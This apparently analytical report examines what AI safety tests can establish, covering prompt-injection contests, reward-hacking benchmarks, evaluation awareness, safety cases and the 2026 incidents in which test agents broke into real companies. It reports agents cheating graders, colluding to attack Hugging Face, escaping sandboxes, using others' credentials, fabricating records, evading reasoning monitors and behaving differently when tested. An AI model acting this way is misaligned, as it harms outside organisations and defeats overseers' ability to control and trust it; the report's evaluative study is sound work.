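NIST considers public contests a unique way to assess how well models withstand prompt injection, which it also calls agent hijacking. Unlike tests that use a fixed list of attacks, contests involve people who change their approach when an attack fails, as a determined criminal would.

Testers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In a contest that Gray Swan reported on in March 2026, an attack counted only if it hijacked an agent and kept the user from noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model withstood them all.

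Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It hides the models' names so contestants cannot go easy on a company they like. It uses attacks from the contests in its benchmarks and keeps the benchmark items private. However, attacks invented against last year's models may work less well on this year's.

The results of a contest also depend on who enters. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. If a few hundred of the best had not entered, the same models could have looked much more secure.

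### Why the units matter

The 2.8% is the average chance, across all the models, that a single attempt works, but attackers rarely stop after one. If each attempt independently had a 2.8% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 35% of the time (1 − 0.972<sup>15</sup>).

Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark already gives the success rate within 15 attacks, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). Its other tests use different units.

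| Test | Unit | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November contest | Successes per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |
| Prompt injection | Success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| Reward hacking | Share of runs with cheating | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

The benchmark's rates cover 15 attempts, while the contest's are per attempt. The 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is therefore far better than the contest's average of 2.8%. If attacks are independent, it corresponds to one success in about 650 attacks. The units also explain most of why NVIDIA's Nemotron scored much worse on the benchmark than in the contest, since its contest rate of 11.4% per attempt would amount to about 84% over 15 attempts.

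These conversions are rough, because attempts in the contest were clearly not all equally likely to succeed. Contestants made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, even someone who stopped after 100 would have had only a 6% chance of never succeeding, yet about three-quarters of contestants never succeeded. Many probably gave up early, but contestants must also have differed in skill or in the models they faced.

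Suppose a tenth of attackers succeed in 28% of their attempts and the rest never succeed. If everyone tries equally often, the average success rate is still 2.8%. But a randomly chosen attacker would have only a 10% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, while a skilled attacker would have a 99% chance. A clinic worried about bored teenagers could reasonably use the 10% figure, but a bank that attracts professional criminals should use the 99% figure.

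### The order of models depends on the property

No model did better in the prompt-injection test than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Gemini 4 Carbon was close behind with 2.5%. Google did less well on reward hacking, where OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

Whitehead's headline says that open models fared worst, which fits the prompt-injection results but not the cheating results. On prompt injection, Nemotron had the highest rate, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model that cheated most often, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is closed, so a bank that ruled out open models to get an honest agent would still have had it on its list.

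Some results are consistent across tests. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than Gemini 4 Neon, and attempts to get its help with chemical weapons (1.4% versus 5.7%) and biological weapons (2.9% versus 6.2%) also succeeded less often. A good result on one test can therefore be mildly encouraging about another, but Google's results show that relying on this is risky.

The reward-hacking results also show how much models from one developer can differ:

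| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Developer's grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | C |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | F |
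| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | C |

Google's three models cover most of the range from best to worst. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. It also cheated more often than Grok 4.7, although xAI's company grade is an F and Google DeepMind's is a C. "Flash" is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, which businesses may well prefer for routine work that an agent does thousands of times a day.

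The developer's name is still somewhat informative. OpenAI's two models scored almost the same, as did Anthropic's, so someone who knew only that a model came from one of these companies could reasonably expect little cheating in this test. But a buyer could not have known beforehand that OpenAI's models would score alike and Google's would not. A label for the developer therefore doesn't carry over to a model until someone has tested it.

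Many models have also been given only some of the tests. Gray Swan has measured reward hacking in 20 models and chemical and biological misuse in 54. It has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, including a rate of 30.7% for "dark patterns" (tricks that manipulate users). A model with fewer results may look better because nobody has run a test it would do badly on.

### How independent Gray Swan is

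News reports call the tracker independent, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, a record of changes and a way to report errors. These are useful, but the policy is a company's promise about its own conduct, and Gray Swan has ties to many of the developers it rates. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises testing and protection to the leading AI developers and to businesses that use their models. A developer that dislikes its results could therefore hire another company, as an unhappy client of an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could. The results of private work also don't have to appear in a public tracker.

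Developers also help create some of the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped design the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian describes, and employees of all five co-wrote the paper on it. Gray Swan also credits Meta on its reward-hacking benchmark. According to Fakti.bg, Gray Swan introduced 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. Its five general risk areas are almost the same as those on the list that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October. Like Artificial Analysis' partners, these developers get to start preparing for the tests before others do, even if the exact questions are secret.

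NVIDIA doesn't seem to have received any favours, since its Nemotron had the highest rate in both the contest and the prompt-injection test. But bad results can be good for Gray Swan's business, because it sells protection. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which Gray Swan had apparently protected. A test by someone else would be more convincing evidence that Gray Swan's product works.

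Gray Swan's most prominent tie is to OpenAI. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also leads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to *Who is Zico Kolter?*, a late 2025 Associated Press interview carried by SecurityWeek. The committee's four members can halt the release of a model they consider unsafe. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter was to sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and observe the for-profit company's board meetings.

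If Kolter still held these posts when the tracker came out, one of the rater's founders was partly responsible for the safety of the models that did best on reward hacking. That would be a conflict of interest, but not evidence that anyone adjusted a score. Google, not OpenAI, came first on prompt injection, and the UK's government testers had also found large differences between models. Still, outsiders cannot repeat tests whose questions are private. Gray Swan could let a government institute rerun a sample of them and publish the results.

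### What the British government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that sells nothing to developers but depends on them for access to unreleased models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text inside simulated computer systems. Each task had clear rules and an intended solution. All five models tried to get around the rules, sometimes by doing things the institute had explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

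Models from the same two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, took the top seven places in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test. The two findings are compatible because the models and tasks were different, and a hacking exercise may lead a model to break rules when office work would not. But Gray Swan's results don't support a claim as broad as "OpenAI's models rarely cheat."

In July 2026 the institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests as attempts to hack "various real-world things". These counts are not rates, because one run may contain several actions, and they are comparable only if both models had a similar number of runs. Even so, Anthropic had the best overall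 grade for safety, and its model took by far the most unsanctioned actions.

In September, the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated cyberattack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that screen for hacking, were off for the Astra tests.

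Under these conditions, the institute measured what the model tends to do without an important safeguard. That is useful to know because classifiers sometimes fail, but a customer can't infer from it how often the finished product would attack someone while booking appointments. The gap between the models matters more than either percentage, but it may not last from one version to the next. In Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, which is a different property, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6.2 Sol.

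Testing a model without its safeguards also does not show whether the safeguards work. The institute tried to check this for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, but could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Customers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the version they received was safe. Transformer adds that companies have no obligation to listen to the institute. A company could truthfully advertise its model as "tested by the UK government" even if the model did badly or the government tested a different configuration.

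### A test that stopped a release

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

The decision is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to stop than that summer's training pauses, which followed break-ins and other incidents in which its agents had already got out of control. This time OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests before the public had access to the model, which is close to what Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy.

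It is harder to say whether OpenAI would act on a different warning. After the break-ins, people were watching closely for agents that exceeded their authority, and another such incident would have been especially damaging. Outsiders also don't know how often the model failed or what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that his committee could request release delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

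It probably helped that the test was narrow. People can see when a model fails to stay within its authorised scope, but OpenAI's managers could have argued for months about whether GPT-6.1 Astra was "responsible".

By mid-November Gray Swan had a report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. Gray Swan's benchmark counts crossing a boundary as cheating, so this result is relevant to the fault that kept the earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, off the market. But Gray Swan tests models when they are released, and its newest reports include no score for GPT-6.1 Astra. Without that score, a buyer cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or whether GPT-6.1 Astra would also have done well in these 25 scenarios.

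## What a test result can and cannot establish

Even a model that never cheated in Gray Swan's test might cheat in actual use. If no failure occurs in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 300 runs without a failure, that limit is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing one run, but only a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 in a row. A model with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass them all. A buyer who can accept only one failure in a million uses would need to see about three million runs without a failure for equally strong evidence.

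The runs also have to be independent. A clean record over Gray Swan's 125 runs would put the limit at 2.4%, but those runs repeat 25 scenarios. If a model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the repeats would add no information, and the limit would be 12%.

Even from a very large sample, testers learn little about situations they left out. In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes the company as reporting "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured." OpenAI now says that tests should match real use in the mix and length of tasks. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, and reports that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in use. So a test can predict behaviour, at least for kinds of failure that somebody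 has already noticed.

Attackers are harder to account for because they don't choose their messages at random. If one message in a million gets a model to leak patient records, a test of 300 random messages will almost certainly miss the problem. But an attacker who finds such a message can reuse it and share it with others.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave more carefully in a test than in ordinary use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study in which nine models had to sort 1,000 records into tests and real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work.

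This awareness can grow while a developer is training a model for other purposes. In an experimental OpenAI training run, signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). The same kind of reasoning became more common as OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

Testers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions the test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%), so counting only disclosures would have wrongly suggested that awareness had fallen.

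On 3 December 2026 OpenAI published *How we measure alignment*, a statement that discusses models detecting when they are being tested. Alignment is how far models behave as their makers intend. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to the company, each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and an environment that seemed realistic to one may look artificial to the next. If a model then changes its behaviour, the test may overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use. The headline makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI admitted its models do adjust their answers.

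The figures behind the statement come from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings they came across while working, then looked for similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae, although one would expect models to behave better when they think somebody is watching. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

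Results seem to have depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack. In an experiment to check this, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions.

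The study covers only six models from one company, and it matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Outsiders can't repeat it because the records are private. But it gives a good reason not to assume that a test score shows a model's best behaviour and that the model must behave worse in real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher writing as peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, the main comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

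If the result holds up, it complicates comparisons between models. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. But Fable also cheated on a task that was not built as a trap, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally, so Fable's advantage on the benchmark may come mostly from recognising traps. Some of Fable's cheating was also easy to miss, because the numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

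GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with Gray Swan's best result, raises the same doubt. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra. Its 0.8% cheating rate may still be accurate, but to find out, somebody would have to compare how it behaves in the test with how it behaves in similar real work.

Researchers respond mainly by making tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one method, which uses real conversations to simulate how people will use a new model. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. When the rate of misbehavior changed substantially from one model to the next, the simulations also predicted the new rate more accurately than older methods did. But a model may still notice a simulation if its details are inconsistent.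 OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get the private conversations that make such tests realistic, so the companies with the most interest in a good result hold the best evidence.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal workings. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. That suggests its ordinary test results made it look safer than it is, though such changes can have other effects. None of these methods is reliable enough for a tester to rule out an effect of awareness on the results. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

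### Whether behaviour can show what a model is hiding

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that better tests will not be enough to verify some claims. Their premise is that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Testers mostly observe what a model does. A model that hides a property during every test leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so no record of good behaviour can prove that the property is absent.

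Tests can support many ordinary claims. They can set bounds on a model's bias or on its failures under specified attacks, and they can show that a model has an ability. Some researchers call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the inference, though such a claim may still be true.

The premise about the law is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, but checked only four against the original text. One was California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them. A developer can do that without proving anything about hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law even if nobody can verify the underlying claim, and say that their subject is verification. So "demands" is too strong for SB 53, but there is still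 a gap between what a company has to show and what the public may think it has shown.

As they argue, good behaviour can't prove that a model has no hidden goal, but it can still count as evidence. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden goal, and a test exposes half of them. Of the 95 models that pass, 5 have a hidden goal, so the risk has fallen from 10% to about 5%. If the test exposed nine of the ten, the risk would fall to about 1%. If it exposed none, the risk would stay at 10%. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often the test exposes models with hidden goals, and testers can't learn this from the passes.

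Claims about models differ a good deal in how much help they can get from tests:

| Claim | What behaviour in tests can do |
|---|---|
| The agent fails in under 1% of tasks like these | Support it, given enough clean runs |
| The model can do something dangerous | Prove it with one genuine success |
| The model cannot do it | Support it weakly, since the model may have held back or the testers may have asked badly |
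| The model has no hidden goal | Refute it if the model gives itself away, otherwise support it weakly |
| The model will behave well next year with new tools | Support it only as far as next year's conditions resemble the test |

Developers can easily slip from reporting a test score to making a broader claim about a model. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* notes that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most aligned model in the world in its announcements. In its technical document, OpenAI claimed only that the model had scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test. The commentary recommends more precise wording: "If you mean ‘better on the evals,’ say that."

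Good behaviour can also be a poor guide to how a model was trained. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, gave three copies of one open model light, medium or heavy training to protect living things. They then put the models under pressure to do irreversible damage, for instance by threatening to decommission them. Averaged over the levels of pressure, the untrained model gave in about 25% of the time and the trained ones between 0.4% and 8.6%. But the trained models gave in more often the more training they had received, so using the scores to judge the amount of training would have ranked them backwards. This is one small study by a single laboratory, and a buyer has more reason to care whether a model gives in than how much training it received. The result is mainly a warning against treating good behaviour as a sign of how hard a developer tried.

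Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add three kinds of evidence from inside the model. The first comes from probes, which are simple programs that try to read a property, such as an intention to deceive, from the model's internal activity. The second comes from altering parts of that activity to find out which ones cause a behaviour, and the third from comparing the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the developer's analysis on secure computers, apply thresholds set beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the analysis failed. Developers would take part voluntarily.

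Seth and Sankarapu cite encouraging early results in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each deception it caught. A developer could also train a model so that the probe classifies its deceptive answers as honest. Seth and Sankarapu think the most serious objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of fragile evidence with another, which is partly why they ask for three kinds of evidence.

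The proposed trial would also begin with an easier problem than the hidden goals that Seth and Sankarapu raise. It accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons. The claim that a model has no hidden goals can't be checked this way. Some of the methods could run securely on small and medium-sized models today, but they admit that the full set is not yet practical for the largest models, where hidden goals would probably matter most.

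### What a failed test establishes

Even a test that cannot prove a model safe can disprove a claim of safety. If a company says its agent never uses other people's passwords, one recorded case refutes the claim, regardless of why the agent did it. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for such cases. According to Infobae, they found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were delaying their work and fabricated records without telling the user. Findings like these can help a buyer decide whether to reject a product, even though nobody can prove the product safe.

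A test failure can refute a company's claim only if the claim is definite and whoever finds the failure is free to publish it. A single failure disproves a claim that a model never does something, but not a claim that it rarely does. Even a high failure rate in a test does not refute a claim about how often a model fails in real use, because the model may have failed by misunderstanding the test, as often happened in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

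Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision can affect the result more than the model's behaviour does. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Its 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails at three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out. Only the 30% rate puts tasks of this length beyond the model's time horizon.

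Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who needs the work done should count it as failure. Someone worried about the most dangerous things a model could do should be more careful about doing so, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. A tester who publishes the score counted both ways lets each reader choose, but an advertisement or news report will probably use only one.

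### Safety cases

A safety case, like Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, presents test results as part of a longer argument about one stated use. It contains the main claim, the smaller claims on which that claim depends, and the evidence for each. It therefore has to include the reasoning that connects a score to a conclusion about harm, which most labels leave to the reader.

Suppose the hospital wants to show that its appointments agent will rarely cancel a patient's visit by mistake. It has 300 clean test runs on its own kind of work, so it assumes that the agent will try to do this at most 1% of the time. It also requires a clerk to approve every cancellation, and in trials the clerks missed 2% of the wrong ones. If the two failures are independent, at most 0.02% of tasks will end in a wrong cancellation, or 200 in a million instead of 10,000. (The 2% is itself an estimate and would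 need its own margin for error.)

Much of this argument depends on the assumption of independence. If the agent gives a convincing but false reason for a cancellation, the clerks will miss more than 2%. This is a realistic concern because Fable 5.2 has given misleading descriptions of its own solutions. Unlike the agent's score alone, the safety case states the assumption, so a reviewer could question it and ask for a trial with plausible false reasons.

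The clerks would protect patients whether the agent was malicious or careless, so the hospital doesn't have to settle whether the model has hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls can limit risk as long as they work, but doubt that a safety case based on tests can support claims about hidden objectives. They argue that safety cases work for aircraft partly because engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits what an aircraft can do. A hospital can create some limits by restricting what the agent can access. A developer that gives a very capable model wide access to its own computers has fewer such limits.

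Developers have begun to use safety cases for their own work. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced them and now requires stronger evidence during training. In November it also agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will check:

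- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claims draw on different evidence, so a model that recognised every test could undermine the second claim without affecting the first. But they are not fully independent, because a lack of recorded attempts would be less reassuring if subversive reasoning were hard to detect. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests, which weakens the fourth claim for GPT-6.2 Astra and therefore the third.

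Transluce, another of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that it will spend six weeks investigating how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they are not getting the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

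## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a check on the labels

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers confirmed that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests of hacking ability. None of the break-ins was public on 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its company grades, so they couldn't have lowered any company's grade. This makes them a rough check on whether companies with better grades have better-behaved models.

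### What happened

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had recognised the intruder as an autonomous AI system but did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

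The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents declined to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning.

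OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in records that its search had skipped. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

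In all four cases, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in tests built by the contractor Irregular had left the connection open. Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one organization and Google's Gemini broke into three. Irregular told Google about the Gemini break-ins in late July, but Google did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked (Rediff, *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, 2026). Until then, Google had been one of the few developers with no disclosed lapse of this kind (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

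Such tests measure what a model can do by itself, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced or removed the safeguards they put around their public products. The Claude models still had their safety training. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta in a letter how it authorises "reduced safety guardrails" during tests.

### The incidents beside the grades

| Developer | Grade, 7 July | When the break-ins happened | When and how they became public |
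|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | January, and April or later | 30 July and 9 September, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI | C | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | C | May | 18 September, after a newspaper's questions |
| Meta | D+ | By early August | 5 or 6 August, from Meta or the press |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | D- to F | Unknown | |

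The four companies known to have had a break-in are the four with the highest grades. If exactly four of the nine companies had break-ins and grades were irrelevant, the chance that those would be the top four is 1 in 126, because there are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine. On its face, this suggests that companies with better grades tend to have more break-ins.

The calculation assumes that the other five companies had no break-ins, which is uncertain. MindStudio's *Are AI Labs Losing Control of Model Training?*, a software vendor's article, describes Z.ai as having automated much of its training but doesn't establish whether Z.ai had a break-in. The calculation also treats the four companies' break-ins as unrelated, although three of the companies used the same contractor, Irregular. If Irregular's mistakes exposed several of its clients, the pattern may mostly reflect who those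 clients were.

A company that runs more hacking tests also gives its models more chances to get out, and the index rewards testing. The four companies with known break-ins had the four best grades in Risk Assessment, from C+ to D+, while the others got a D- or an F.

More capable models can do more damage when they go wrong. This fits OpenAI's case best, because its agents found previously unknown security flaws. Anthropic says Claude used only basic techniques, but each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a weaker model might have given up or lost track before it reached anyone's data.

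Disclosure matters at least as much. Anthropic tried to contact the three organizations in its first report, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. These break-ins might never have come to light if Anthropic had not searched its records. A company that doesn't search would have no break-ins to report, even if some had occurred.

Suppose a careful company runs 10,000 hacking tests, its models break out in one of every 5,000, and it reports every case. On average, the public hears of two break-ins. A careless company runs 500 tests, its models break out in one of every 500, and each case has a 20% chance of becoming public, so the public hears of 0.2 on average. The careful company looks ten times worse, even though its models are a tenth as likely to break out of a given test.

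Timing weakens the comparison further. Google's break-ins and at least some of Anthropic's took place before 3 June, so the grades could not have predicted them. Only OpenAI's attack clearly came after the grades. But agents had already begun leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of these later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Outside reviewers could hardly have based their grades on evidence whose importance OpenAI itself had overlooked.

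### What the break-ins count against

The break-ins are evidence against treating the best grade in a group as a good grade. They cast less doubt on the grade itself, because someone who read Anthropic's C+ as a middling mark would have had less reason to be surprised by them. They are no reason to prefer a company with an F.

The break-ins are also evidence against using a grade for a company's policies to predict what its models will do. After the incidents, Anthropic tested its models on simulated versions of them. One was a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Another was a set of ordinary technical jobs that the model could finish only by probing or breaking the limits of its test environment.

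| Model | Runs with severe harm in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

All six models come from Anthropic, the company with the C+. Mythos 5.1 was second worst of the six in one exercise and best in the other. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, did comparatively well in the simulated hacking exercise. In a simplified replay of the Hugging Face attack, none of these models attacked. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably inflated, because the program running the hacking exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models did severe harm only when they had correctly concluded that some or all of the situation was fake.

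The developers' own tests were poor predictors too. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real.

Developers' reports on specific models had contained more information about this particular danger than the grades did. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model, when told to try to escape a closed test environment, had succeeded and emailed a researcher. In May, OpenAI said that one of its internal models had got around similar restrictions to post results on a public website. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes both cases. Anthropic had also reported milder forms of the same recklessness in the technical documents for earlier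 models.

The break-ins are weaker evidence about the products that customers use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the benchmark could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the public version. A fall from 10% to 0.1%, for example, would still leave 1,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. Anthropic found that its classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's stated belief that everything was simulated. Both companies ran these checks themselves, after they knew what to look for.

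Anthropic also held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time. The standard covers dealings with suppliers, and Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with one of its suppliers. The auditors may have made no mistake, but a buyer would have been wrong to think the certificate ruled out such lapses.

### How companies and raters responded

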